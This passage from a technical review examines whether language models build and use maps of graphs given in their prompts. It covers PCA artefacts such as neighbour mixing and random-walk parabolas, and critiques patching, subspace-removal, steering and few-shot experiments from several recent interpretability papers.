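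Exact copying of word pairs cannot explain that result, but a more flexible induction circuit might, if its heads could match words that had occurred in similar surroundings as well as identical words. Neighbour mixing could help such heads find a match, because it would make words from the same position, which have the same neighbours, more alike. Repeating the head ablations on this version would show whether the previous-token and induction heads are still essential when the right answer has never followed the current word.

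## How PCA draws graphs and curves from random vectors

Arditi's explanation of the grid depends on the claim that PCA will draw a map of the graph from vectors with no arrangement of their own, once each has been mixed with its neighbours. Simple arithmetic is enough to confirm this and to work out how much of the order in such a plot exists in the full space. Even without a graph, PCA turns random changes that accumulate over time or over layers into smooth curves.

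### Mixing each vector with its neighbours

The toy model in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives each of the 16 words on the grid a random vector of 4,096 numbers. PCA of these vectors shows a shapeless cloud. The model then applies one step of neighbour mixing, which adds to each vector the mean of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)} e_j$$

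PCA of the 16 new vectors shows a clear grid. Adding the neighbours' average to each word's vector imitates what a previous-token head does on average. Over a long walk, each of a word's neighbours precedes it about equally often, so the word's class mean contains its own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors.

The grid comes from the mixing, not from chance patterns in the random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, so all 16 vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly the same distance apart. PCA would find almost no shape in them before the mixing.

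### Why a ring appears

The calculation is easiest for a ring of 16 words, where every word has two neighbours. Treat the random vectors as exactly perpendicular and of length one, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $E$, so that $EE^\top = I$. Mixing multiplies $E$ by a matrix $M$ with 1 on the diagonal and ½ for each neighbour. The dot products between the mixed vectors are then

$$XX^\top = M E E^\top M^\top = M^2$$

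The random vectors have dropped out, leaving only the ring. This matters because $XX^\top$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $X^\top X$, the matrix PCA normally uses, and its eigenvectors give the words' positions on each component, up to scale.

On a ring, the eigenvectors are waves. Give word $j$ the value $\cos(2\pi kj/16)$, where $k$ is the number of full cycles around the ring. The average of a word's two neighbours is its own value times $\cos(2\pi k/16)$, so mixing multiplies the whole wave by

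$$\mu_k = 1 + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{16}\right)$$

The same is true of the sine wave with $k$ cycles. The wave with $k=0$ has the same value for every word, so centring removes it. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to $k=1$, which has one cosine and one sine. Plotting the cosine against the sine places the words around a circle in the right order.

The variance in each wave is proportional to $\mu_k^2$. These squares add up to 24 over all 16 waves, or 20 without $k=0$. The two waves with $k=1$ contribute 2 × 1.924² ≈ 7.4, which is 37% of that 20.

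| Components | Cycles around the ring | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 29% |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 19% |
| 7 and 8 | 4 | 10% |
| 9 to 15 | 5 or more | 5% |

A plot of components 3 and 4 would also look orderly, but words from opposite sides of the ring would land on the same point.

Repeating the calculation for the 4 by 4 grid, where words have two, three or four neighbours, again gives 37% for the first two components. The gap between the two middle columns is about twice as wide as the outer gaps, so the squeezed edges in Llama's plots are not evidence against neighbour mixing.

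The circle still comes first when the mixing is weaker and each vector receives only a quarter of its neighbours' mean, but it accounts for 20% of the variance instead of 37%. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, the circle would come first however weak the mixing, because PCA only ranks directions by variance. Real random vectors have small accidental similarities, which would hide the circle if the mixing were weak enough.

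This extends Arditi's explanation to a case he did not test. In Park and colleagues' ring prompts of separate pairs, a word follows one of its neighbours only half the time. The rest of the time it follows unrelated words, whose vectors average out to the same vector for every word, and centring removes that average. The neighbours are therefore mixed in at half strength, and on a ring of 16 words the circle would account for 27% of the variance.

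The mixture must include the word's own vector. If each vector were replaced by its neighbours' mean, the multiplier would be $\cos(2\pi k/16)$, which has the same magnitude at $k=8$ as at $k=0$. The first component would then separate every other word on the ring from the words between them, instead of drawing a circle.

### Distances in the plot and in the full space

The full set of distances between the mixed vectors is very different from the distances on the circle. Each mixed vector has a squared length of 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Two neighbouring words have a dot product of 1, because each contains half of the other, so their squared distance is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1. Words two steps apart each contain half of the word between them, so their dot product is ¼ and their squared distance is 2.5. Words three or more steps apart have nothing in common, so their squared distance is always 3.

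| Steps apart on the ring | Squared distance, all dimensions | Squared distance, first two components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.85 |

In the plot, opposite words are 5.1 times as far apart as neighbours. In the full space they are only 1.7 times as far apart as neighbours, and no farther apart than words three steps from each other. The plot therefore suggests a long-range order that is absent from the distances between the vectors. PCA creates that order by fitting many short-range relations into one plane.

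However, the two plotted directions do exist in the vectors, so a later layer whose weights happened to read them could recover a word's approximate position on the ring. Testing whether any layer does this requires intervening on those components.

A single summary number can hide the difference. Distance correlation, the measure Lepori and colleagues used, is 0.98 for the ring in the plot and 0.68 in the full space. The 0.68 comes entirely from words one or two steps apart, though it could be mistaken for fairly good evidence of a global map. The average distance between words at each number of steps would be more informative.

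More rounds of mixing would create real long-range order. Each round extends the reach by two steps, so after four rounds even opposite words on this ring have something in common. The circle's share of the variance rises to 51% after two rounds, 68% after four and 87% after eight. Measuring distances in Llama between words three or more steps apart would therefore help show whether one round of mixing is enough to describe it.

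### Energy minimisation predicts the same picture

Park and colleagues explain the grid through Dirichlet energy and prove a theorem that connects low energy to PCA. Here, a pattern gives each word one number, and the squares of these numbers add up to one. The pattern with the lowest energy, $z^{(1)}$, gives every word the same number and has zero energy. The next, $z^{(2)}$, has the lowest energy among patterns at right angles to the first, and so on. Using $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$ as the coordinates of each word gives a spectral embedding, a standard way to draw a graph.

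The theorem needs a condition that stops all the vectors from collapsing to a single point. Any matrix $H$ of word vectors can be split into perpendicular patterns $u_k$ across the words, with sizes $\sigma_k$ (its singular values, from largest to smallest). The condition requires each of the first few sizes to be at least some fixed positive number $\varepsilon_k$, with $\varepsilon_1 > \varepsilon_2 > \dots$. The energy of the whole matrix is

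$$E(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, E(u_k)$$

This is smallest when each size equals its lower limit and the patterns with the lowest energy have the largest sizes. The constant pattern has the largest size, but centring removes that pattern. So if the condition covers at least three patterns, the first two principal components are $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$.

On the ring, these are the same two waves that neighbour mixing puts first. Counting each link once, the wave with $k$ cycles has an energy of

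$$2 - 2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{16}\right) = 4 - 2\mu_k$$

so the waves that mixing amplifies most are those with the lowest energy. The agreement goes further than the picture. Setting the lower limits $\varepsilon_k$ to the mixing multipliers $\mu_k$ makes the mixed random vectors a solution to Park and colleagues' minimisation problem. (Some of the limits are then equal, which leaves the axes free to rotate.) The same 16 vectors can thus be the result of one averaging step and also minimise the energy under these constraints. Finding that a model's vectors have this form does not reveal which process produced them.

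Park and colleagues also measured how well the theorem fits. The absolute cosine between each principal component and the matching spectral pattern was about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the honeycomb. Values this high are very unlikely by chance, but they aren't evidence for energy minimisation over mixing. Arditi's toy grid would score 0.99 on the same measure once both sets of axes have the same orientation. That orientation is arbitrary on a square grid because $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$ have equal energy.

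Both accounts predict the picture, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Ablating heads gives more useful evidence because it connects the grid to a specific part of the model.

### Why the grid appears late

Simple mixing does not explain why the grid appears only late in the walk. Yang and colleagues offer a possible explanation they call double convergence, in which one process runs along the context and another runs through the layers.

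As the context grows, each word's vector approaches a limit that depends only on the word. At position $k$, the vector is within $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ of that limit, where $\gamma$ is a constant for the layer, so the bound at position 1,600 is a quarter of the bound at position 100. An attention layer then averages these limits over a set of words, such as the current word's neighbours, weighted by frequency. Its output settles in the same way but with a larger constant, so later layers may need more context than earlier ones for their vectors to settle.

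Each layer repeats the averaging, much like another round of mixing in the toy ring. Yang and colleagues prove that the ratio of abrupt to gradual patterns across the graph goes to zero as first the context and then the number of layers grows without limit.

This would explain why the grid becomes sharper with more context, but it does not predict when the grid will appear. The deviation only has an upper bound, so vectors that settled much earlier would also satisfy it. A deviation that falls steadily with $1/\sqrt{k}$ also does not imply a sudden change.

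The theory also takes the attention patterns as given, assuming that each layer's attention is a mixture of four kinds: to earlier copies of the current word, to its neighbours, to all words, and to the first token. Yang and colleagues found that these account for over 70% of the attention connections in real models. But a head can attend to all the earlier neighbours of "apple" only if the model has already identified them from the prompt. Some of the delay could come from that step, which the theory leaves out.

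The theory's definition of attention to neighbours requires a head to spread its attention over all of a word's neighbours, roughly in proportion to their frequency. Previous-token heads do not fit this definition because they attend to one neighbour at a time, and the spread appears only after averaging over many occurrences. Induction heads are a closer match, but the grid remained when Arditi ablated the strongest ones. Weaker induction heads may have done the averaging instead, though the theory and the ablations are still hard to reconcile.

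A direct test would be to measure how far each activation is shifted towards the previous word at different points in the walk. If the shift is the same after 200 words as after 1,400, the heads are mixing neighbours at a constant rate and something else must explain the delay. If the shift grows, the mixing depends on context.

Yang and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory by adding errors to the walk, with a 1% chance at each step of a jump to a random word. With enough context, the model's predictions stopped including invalid steps, although the prompt still contained them. The researchers attribute this to the fading of abrupt patterns. An induction circuit could produce the same result if the test counts only the most probable next word, because a valid neighbour would have followed the current word in at least a fifth of cases, and any particular wrong word in fewer than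 one in a thousand.

### Smooth curves from accumulated noise

The second artefact comes from a random walk that adds a random change to a vector at every step, unlike the grid walk, which moves between words. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA turns such a path into smooth waves when there are many more dimensions than steps.

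The reason is again that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Let $x_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ steps, each of length one. The dot product of $x_s$ and $x_t$ is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. Now rescale time to run from 0 to 1 and apply this table of dot products to a cosine wave with $k$ half-cycles:

$$\int_0^1 \min(s,t)\cos(\pi k t)\,dt = \frac{\cos(\pi k s) - 1}{\pi^2k^2}$$

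The result is the same wave divided by $\pi^2k^2$, minus a constant that centring removes. The waves are therefore the principal components, with eigenvalues of $1/(\pi^2k^2)$. Since $\sum 1/k^2 = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ explains

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. (The total must be that of the centred data. Dividing by the uncentred total would give only 20% for the first.)

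The first component moves steadily from one end to the other. The second goes out and comes back, turning at the halfway point. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched this prediction almost exactly. The steps can come from almost any distribution, as long as their average is zero and they vary in many more directions than there are steps.

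This affects plots of the residual stream, because every layer adds its output to the stream. Recording one position in Llama-3.1-8B before the first layer and after each of the 32 layers gives 33 points in 4,096 dimensions. If the layers' outputs were unrelated to one another and similar in size, PCA would still draw a parabola. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* describes such graphs that people had interpreted as two behaviours, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and returns to its starting level. In the post's simulations, a random walk in five dimensions still looked random in a PCA plot, but 250 points of a walk in 500 dimensions formed a smooth curve.

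In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that smooth signals, or signals that are shifted copies of each other, can also produce wave-like components. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording point out that very different datasets can share the same principal components.

The effect of shifts is easy to derive. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but at slightly different times. Neuron $i$ has a response of size $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$, so its activity is approximately

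$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

The second term looks like a separate signal that rises and then falls below zero, although there is only one signal in the data.

The grid plots are mostly safe from this artefact, because class means have no order in time. However, if all the activations drifted slowly during the window, neighbouring words could have slightly more similar class means, because a walk visits them close together in time. On a 4 by 4 grid this effect should be small, because after about ten steps the walk's position depends little on where it started. It could matter more for a large graph or a single short window.

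### When a turning point means something

A parabola in a PCA plot does not show that the process behind it is random, and the curve may still contain information. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained an image classifier, ResNet-50-v2, to 71% accuracy and applied PCA to its weights during training. The network had clearly learned something, but the paths closely resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component explained more of the variance.

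A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* makes a stronger claim: when a system develops in stages, the first principal component tends to act as a kind of clock, and the turning points of the second tend to line up with the middle of the development, even if that is far from the middle of the recording. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only part of a proof, and advised readers to treat the idea with caution.

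Shortening the record is a simple way to test whether a turning point reflects a real change. The first half of a random walk is itself a random walk, so its turning point would fall a quarter of the way through the original record instead of halfway. A turn caused by a real change should stay near the same step, as long as the shorter record still includes it.

The turn in Olsson and colleagues' PCA of training has independent support, because the in-context learning score and the predictions for particular tokens changed at the same time. They also fitted one set of axes to 12 models together, so noise in a single model was less likely to determine the shape of the curve.

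### Structure that comes from the data

Activations can reflect a pattern in the prompt that the model doesn't use. For example, a program could assign each word a random vector and keep a running total, halving the total at each step and then adding the current word's vector. This program cannot make predictions and has no built-in information about graphs. But if the prompt is a walk around a ring of 16 words, and an experimenter averages the program's totals for each word, plotting the averages on their first two principal components will show the ring. These two components will explain about a third of the variance.

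The ring appears because a walk's recent positions are good predictors of its current one. Almost any system that retains some information about recent words will have this structure in its class means. Language models retain such information for many reasons, including ordinary grammar. A visible graph is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the graph itself, even when the pattern is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

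### Checking a PCA plot

A useful null model lacks the feature being tested but shares the real data's other features. For graph tracing, it could be the running total above, or random vectors mixed to the same degree as the activations. For a path through layers or training, it could be a random walk with the same step sizes. Repeatedly flipping the sign of each recorded step at random and summing the steps would produce many such walks. If the first component explains 90% of the variance in the real path but about 61% in the artificial ones, the real path has a direction that accumulated noise does not account for.

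What a **permutation test** can rule out depends on what the experimenter shuffles. Shuffling the words among the positions on a graph can rule out chance but not neighbour mixing, which produces a real fit to the graph. For a path over time, shuffling the order of the points has no effect on PCA, which ignores order. Shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the smoothness along with any other structure, so even a pure random walk would look highly significant. This test is better suited to data without an order in time. For example, *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* compared the variance explained with that from 10,000 permutations of data in which each row was a separate set of three simulation settings.

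SOCR, a set of statistics teaching materials from the University of Michigan, lists parallel analysis and the broken-stick rule among the ways to decide how many components to keep. Parallel analysis keeps the components that explain more variance than they would in random data of the same size. For the toy ring, that baseline is about 6.7% per component, so parallel analysis would keep the first six, although only two of them form the circle. The broken-stick rule compares the components' shares of the variance with the pieces of a stick broken at random. The largest of 15 pieces would average 22% of the stick, while the toy's first component explains 18.5% of the variance, so the rule would keep none. When standard rules disagree this much, showing the full list of shares and plotting several pairs of components is better than relying on a cut-off.

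**Held-out data.** The test data should come from separate runs, because points left out of a single random walk would still fall on the curve fitted to the rest. A second, independent walk would have almost no variance along the first walk's axes, because its steps point in unrelated directions. In a language model, a curve through the layers might recur on new prompts only because each layer adds a similar constant to every text. Subtracting each layer's average over many prompts before fitting would remove that constant. Passing a held-out test shows that a pattern is reproducible but doesn't show that the model uses it, since the toy grid would also pass as long as the words keep their positions and original vectors.

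## Whether the model uses the geometry

Ablating previous-token heads both lowers accuracy and breaks up the grid, so it cannot show whether the accuracy depends on the grid. Testing that requires changing activations along the grid's directions while leaving the heads intact. Park and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind for their original paper, and other researchers have since run several more.

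### Moving a word to another place

Park and colleagues took the activation $h$ of the last word in the prompt and moved it to the position of another word $j$ in the PCA plot. They left everything outside the plotted components unchanged:

$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big((\bar h_j - h)\cdot v_k\big)\, v_k$$

Here $\bar h_j$ is the average activation of word $j$ over the last 200 positions, $v_k$ is the $k$th principal component, and $m$ is 2 or 3. If the last word is "apple" and the target is "sand", the model should now continue with a neighbour of "sand". The experiment used 1,000 random prompts for each graph and moved the last word to each of the other positions in turn. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target.

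| Change to the last word | Grid | Ring | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 57% | 61% | 30% |
| Three components moved | 68% | 77% | 42% |
| No change | 17% | 20% | 7% |
| Random vector | 16% | 17% | 6% |

The controls are above zero because two words can share a neighbour. On the grid, a model that predicted only neighbours of the original word would still be right about the target 14% of the time.

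Moving the coordinates clearly changes the predictions. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and conclude only that the components have *some* causal role. The experiment cannot show that the model uses the plane as a map, because the plotted directions also carry information about which word is which. In the toy ring of 16 words, where each word's random vector is mixed with its neighbours' vectors, moving a word to the opposite side of the plane adds 0.48 of the target's own vector and 0.44 of each of its neighbours' vectors, and subtracts the same amounts of the original word's vector and its neighbours' vectors. If later layers turn those word vectors into logits, the target's neighbours will become more probable even if the model never uses positions or distances.

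The gain from adding a third component fits this reading. Two components are enough to draw the grid, so the third must add something else that helps the model treat "apple" as "sand".

A random vector is also a weak control, because it points almost entirely in directions unrelated to the 16 words. Random directions from the 15-dimensional space in which the class means differ would be a harder test, since they too would carry information about the words.

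### Removing the plane

In his blog post, which has not been peer reviewed, jackransome removed the geometry instead of moving a word within it. The plane varies slightly between walks, even with the same words in the same places. He therefore took the top two components from each of ten walks, applied PCA to those 20 directions, and kept the top three, which explained 93.3% of the variation between them. He then removed this three-dimensional subspace during ten new walks of 1,500 words.

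Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. The difference is evidence against the strictest version of Arditi's view, that no later layer uses the grid.

The random subspace is a weak control here too. On average, three random directions out of 4,096 contain 0.07% of the variance in the activations, so removing them takes away almost nothing. The plane through the toy ring contains 37% of the variance between words, and removing it deletes 24% of each word's own vector and 44% of what the word has received from each neighbour. An induction circuit needs information about both the word and its neighbours to find a match, so removing the plane could lower accuracy even if no component uses the ring arrangement.

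Swapping the words' coordinates in the plane at every occurrence could separate these possibilities. Mirroring the grid gives nearly every word another word's coordinates but keeps neighbours together, while a random shuffle also separates neighbours. If the model uses the arrangement, mirroring should do much less harm than a shuffle that moves the words equally far.

jackransome also combined the subspace removal with head ablation. Removing the subspace and the top two "copy heads" (apparently the previous-token heads) did more harm than removing either alone. With the top 32 copy heads ablated, accuracy was 28%, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20%. He concludes that the geometry is a significant part, but not all, of how these heads contribute.

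Losses that add up can suggest that two components work independently, but this depends on the scale used to measure the losses. The table compares the effect of removing the subspace with and without the 32 heads, using the 19.8% baseline for a model that has information only about which words are in use.

| Heads | Accuracy before and after removal | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
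|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 89.4% → 69.5% | 19.9 | 1.31 | 29% |
| Top 32 ablated | 28% → 20% | 8 | 0.44 | Nearly all |

The subspace seems to matter less after the ablation if we measure its effect in percentage points or log-odds, and more if we measure it as a share of the remaining accuracy. Accuracy was also so close to chance that it could not fall much further. These figures are therefore poor evidence for or against independence.

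The extra loss shows that something useful remained along those directions after the 32 heads were ablated. It could have come from weaker previous-token heads, which would fit Arditi's account, or from the words' own vectors. In Arditi's experiment the grid was no longer visible after a similar ablation, so the useful part may not have been the grid. A PCA plot from the same run and the variance left in the subspace would help settle whether it was.

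### Two graphs and two mechanisms

Kowalyshyn and colleagues (May 2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B uses an induction circuit and a representation of the whole graph in parallel. They base this on prompts that mix walks on a grid with walks on a ring, and on interventions that make the model favour one graph over the other.

They first fitted accuracy to a curve that rises as evidence accumulates:

$$\hat p(N) = p_0 + (q-p_0)\,\sigma\big(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big), \qquad b = b_0 - \lambda C$$

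where $N$ is the length of the context, $p_0$ and $q$ are the accuracies before and after the rise, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ makes later words count for less. The starting bias $b$ depends on the graph's complexity $C$, measured as the number of links times the bits needed to name a word. This gives 24 × 4 = 96 for the grid and 16 × 4 = 64 for the ring. The fitted $\lambda$ was positive, meaning that the model needed more evidence for the more complex graph. They argue that an induction circuit would show no such preference.

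With only two graphs, however, $\lambda$ is just the difference between two starting biases divided by 32, so anything that delays the grid relative to the ring will make $\lambda$ positive. For example, the grid has 48 ordered pairs of neighbours and the ring has 32, so each pair on the grid recurs less often, which could slow a circuit that needs several repetitions. The rise in grid accuracy also came later when more of the prompt came from the ring. A copying circuit would show the same delay, because such a prompt contains fewer steps on the grid.

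Their second argument relies on the subspaces in the PCA plots being perpendicular, but PCA would produce perpendicular subspaces in any case. As a next step, they propose measuring the angles between the subspaces and the patterns expected from each graph.

The interventions test more directly whether the model uses the geometry. For activation patching, they made 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from each graph, and both prompts ended with the same word. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced its final activation at a chosen layer with the activation from the other, the donor. To score the result, they took the average logit of the word's neighbours on the donor's graph and subtracted the average for its neighbours on the other graph. They then rescaled this difference so that 0 meant no effect and 1 meant the model behaved as if it had read the donor prompt.

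| Layer | Effect of patching | Contrast for links absent from the receiving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.0 |

The 0.99 was almost inevitable. The prediction depends only on the final position's activation after the last of the 32 layers, so replacing that whole vector near the end transfers the answer however the model computed it. The 0.60 at layer 16 is more informative, since it suggests that much of the relevant information has reached the final position by halfway through the network.

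The last column is meant to rule out copying. It counts only neighbours on the donor's graph that had never appeared next to the final word in the receiving prompt. By layer 26 the patch favoured these words too. But the donor prompt was a 1,400-word walk on that graph, so it would normally have contained each of those links many times. An induction circuit could have copied the right neighbours during the donor run, and the patch would then have carried them across. To rule out copying, the links would have to be missing from both prompts.

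To steer the model, Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation after ring walks from the average after grid walks, using 1,000 prompts of each kind. They then added multiples of this vector to the final activation in new ring prompts. Adding five times the vector moved the model 45% of the way towards the grid, averaged over layers 20 to 28. A random vector of the same length moved it 2%, and a vector computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels moved it −0.6%. Subtracting five times the vector moved the model 19% in the opposite direction.

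This is good evidence that the difference between grid and ring prompts affects the output, and the controls show that the size of the change alone does not explain the effect. But adding the vector once, at its natural size, moved the model by only 9%. Most of the difference between the two predictions must therefore depend on the current word or the particular prompt, as copying would produce.

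Part of the steering effect could also come from word frequency. If the words kept the same places across prompts, a third of the steps on the grid would have landed on its four central words, compared with a quarter of the steps on the ring for the same four words. A vector that only made those words more likely would favour the grid slightly. Ring walks that visited each word as often as the grid walks did would remove this difference.

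The results are compatible with two mechanisms, but an induction circuit alone may explain them, because each intervention could have transferred information the circuit had copied. Kowalyshyn and colleagues did not ablate any heads, but they list ablation as a next step. If patching and steering still worked with the top induction heads ablated, the case for a second mechanism would be much stronger.

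### When an intervention works by the wrong route

Makelov and colleagues found that changing only part of an activation can change the output through a direction that the model does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for "apple" and −1 for "bird", but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both words, so it normally has no effect, but later layers would respond strongly if it changed. The model tells the two words apart by some other route. An experimenter now chooses the direction halfway between the two coordinates, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt 2$, and copies the "apple" value along $v$ into a run on "bird":

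$$(-1,0) + \sqrt2\,v = (0,1)$$

The output changes because the second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, but the experimenter concludes that the model stores the word along $v$. Removing $v$ instead of patching it is no safer, because that turns (−1, 0) into (−½, ½), which also changes the second coordinate.

Patching the coordinates separately reveals the problem, because neither patch has any effect. No layer reads the first coordinate, and the second has the same value in both runs. In a real network, an experimenter can use the weights of the next component to split a direction into a part that the component reads and a part that it does not read. If patching only the part it reads has no effect, the original success was an illusion.

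The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because they can find unused directions that later layers are sensitive to. Park and colleagues and jackransome chose directions by variance instead. PCA gives no weight to a coordinate that is the same for every word, so it could not have selected $v$ in this example. The same applies to the six directions that Hu and colleagues found for addition. PCA does not remove the danger entirely, because it gives a little weight to a coordinate that varies slightly, and that may be enough to affect the output if later layers are very sensitive to it.

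Moving a word on the grid has a related weakness, because it combines the plane coordinates of "sand" with everything else from "apple", and the model may never produce that combination by itself. Kowalyshyn and colleagues avoid both problems by patching in a whole activation from a real run, but copying everything means they cannot isolate the geometry. Their steering vector has no component in directions where the grid and ring averages are the same, though multiplying it by five could push the activation outside its normal range.

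### Good geometry and poor answers

If the model has a usable map of the graph, it should be able to use it for more than predicting the next step of the walk. Lepori and colleagues (February 2026) tested this on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, using the four models in which they had found the geometry.

In their first experiment, the model still had to name a neighbour of the last word. In one version, the walk was part of the model's own reply, so the model had to continue it immediately. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens came between the last word and the answer. They tested 1,000 arrangements of words for each model and graph. The models reliably gave a valid word when they could continue immediately, but struggled when the formatting tokens came first.

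The geometry was about equally good in both versions, as measured by Dirichlet energy and distance correlation, and if anything slightly better with the delay. Increasing the context to 1,500 words did not help. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert", meaning that a researcher can decode them but the model does not use them to answer.

An induction circuit could simply explain the drop in accuracy after the delay. When the walk is in the model's reply, the last token is the current word, and the circuit can match it to earlier occurrences. After the delay, the last token is a formatting token, so the circuit has nothing useful to match. Repeating the current word just before the answer would test this explanation. If accuracy recovered, the delay would have removed only the cue, and the model would still have all the information it needed to copy.

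The result shows that good geometry does not guarantee good predictions, even on the same task. The geometry may still be useful for an immediate continuation, where jackransome found that removing it did harm.

The second experiment used a task that the models could not solve directly by copying. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words related by a fixed move on the graph, such as two steps down, and then a new word. The models had to work out the rule and apply it to the new word. On the 4 by 4 grid they reached about 40% accuracy for both one-step and two-step rules, and they did poorly in most other settings.

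Even the 40% is weak evidence that the models used a map. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 33%. The two-step rule has only eight possible pairs on this grid, with no word in more than one pair, and the prompt showed six of them. Those six pairs and the query use 13 of the 16 words, so a model could rule those out and have a one-in-three chance of guessing the answer from the remaining three.

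Lepori and colleagues tested whether the rule itself was too hard by giving the models the coordinates of every word. Some models then scored above 75% on the 4 by 4 grid, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. They also measured the geometry of the words in the example pairs, which matched the grid less well than it had in the walk. The map that formed during the walk had not carried over well to the example pairs.

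They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which can write out intermediate steps before answering. These did better on lines, but their accuracy dropped sharply on grids. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, were almost perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly.

### Demonstrations from other graphs

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) reports that models can learn the two-step task from complete demonstrations. Each demonstration has its own walk, example pairs and answer, with the words in a different arrangement. The main tests used three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, five kinds of graph and up to 32 demonstrations. Accuracy rose in every case, and also when the demonstrations used different kinds of graph from the query.

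The researchers trained a linear probe that projects each word's activation to a point $z$ in a few dimensions and predicts whether two words are neighbours from the distance between their points:

$$p_{uv} = \sigma\big(\beta - \lVert z_u - z_v\rVert^2\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a learned threshold. The probe found neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not improve the map of the walk. They did change which directions contained it. The words in the example pairs also came to fit the graph better, which is where Lepori and colleagues had found the geometry to be poor.

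To test whether the models used the map more, the researchers removed the probe's directions from every word in the final walk, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this up to 20 times. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at right angles to the probe's directions. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the log-probability of the correct answer in four of the 15 combinations of model and graph.

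| Model and grid | Map removed, no demonstrations | Random, no demonstrations | Map removed, 16 demonstrations | Random, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 × 4 | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 × 4 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 × 4 | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-14B, 3 × 5 | −0.022 | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.018 |

The researchers compare the harm from removing the map with the harm from the random control. The difference grew with more demonstrations in all 15 combinations, significantly in 12, so they conclude that the models used the map more as demonstrations were added.

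The separate figures are less clear. With demonstrations, removing the map did more harm in eight combinations and less in seven, while the random control did less harm in all 15. The drop in harm from the random control accounted for most of the increase in the difference in every combination except the 3 by 5 grid in Qwen3-14B, where most of the change came from removing the map. The models may simply have become less sensitive to random disturbances when the prompt was longer.

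Elimination is a problem for the accuracy results too. When the researchers shuffled the words of the final walk, which removes its information about the graph, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as with the real walk. Most of their improvement therefore came from something other than the map. Demonstrations made models more likely to choose one of the three words that had not yet appeared in a pair. When they did, they were right more often than the one time in three expected by chance, so elimination does not explain all of their accuracy.

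Three closed models showed a much clearer gap between real and shuffled walks, and one, GPT-6.1-Terra, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. This is the best evidence that a model can use the structure of a graph from its prompt to answer a different question. But the researchers could not inspect these models' activations, so it is unknown whether the geometry produced these results.

The study agrees with Lepori and colleagues that models do poorly on this task without demonstrations. The two disagree on whether demonstrations help, since Lepori and colleagues also tried a prompt with three worked presentations of the task and found poor performance. Their designs differ in several ways that could explain this:

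- Lepori and colleagues kept the words in the same places in all three presentations, while the later study rearranged them each time and used up to 32 demonstrations.
- Their presentations each had a walk of 500 words and three example pairs, compared with walks of 48 to 80 words and usually six or more pairs.
- The later study scored the Qwen3 models by which of the graph's words had the highest logit, so they could not fail by answering with some other word.

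Running both kinds of demonstration on the same models, with the same scoring and a shuffled-walk control, would show which difference matters.

### A subspace for concepts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, found stronger evidence that a model uses the geometry, in a task based on real word meanings. The model sees descriptions paired with words and then has to name the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1 70B was right 75% of the time with one example and 88% with 24.

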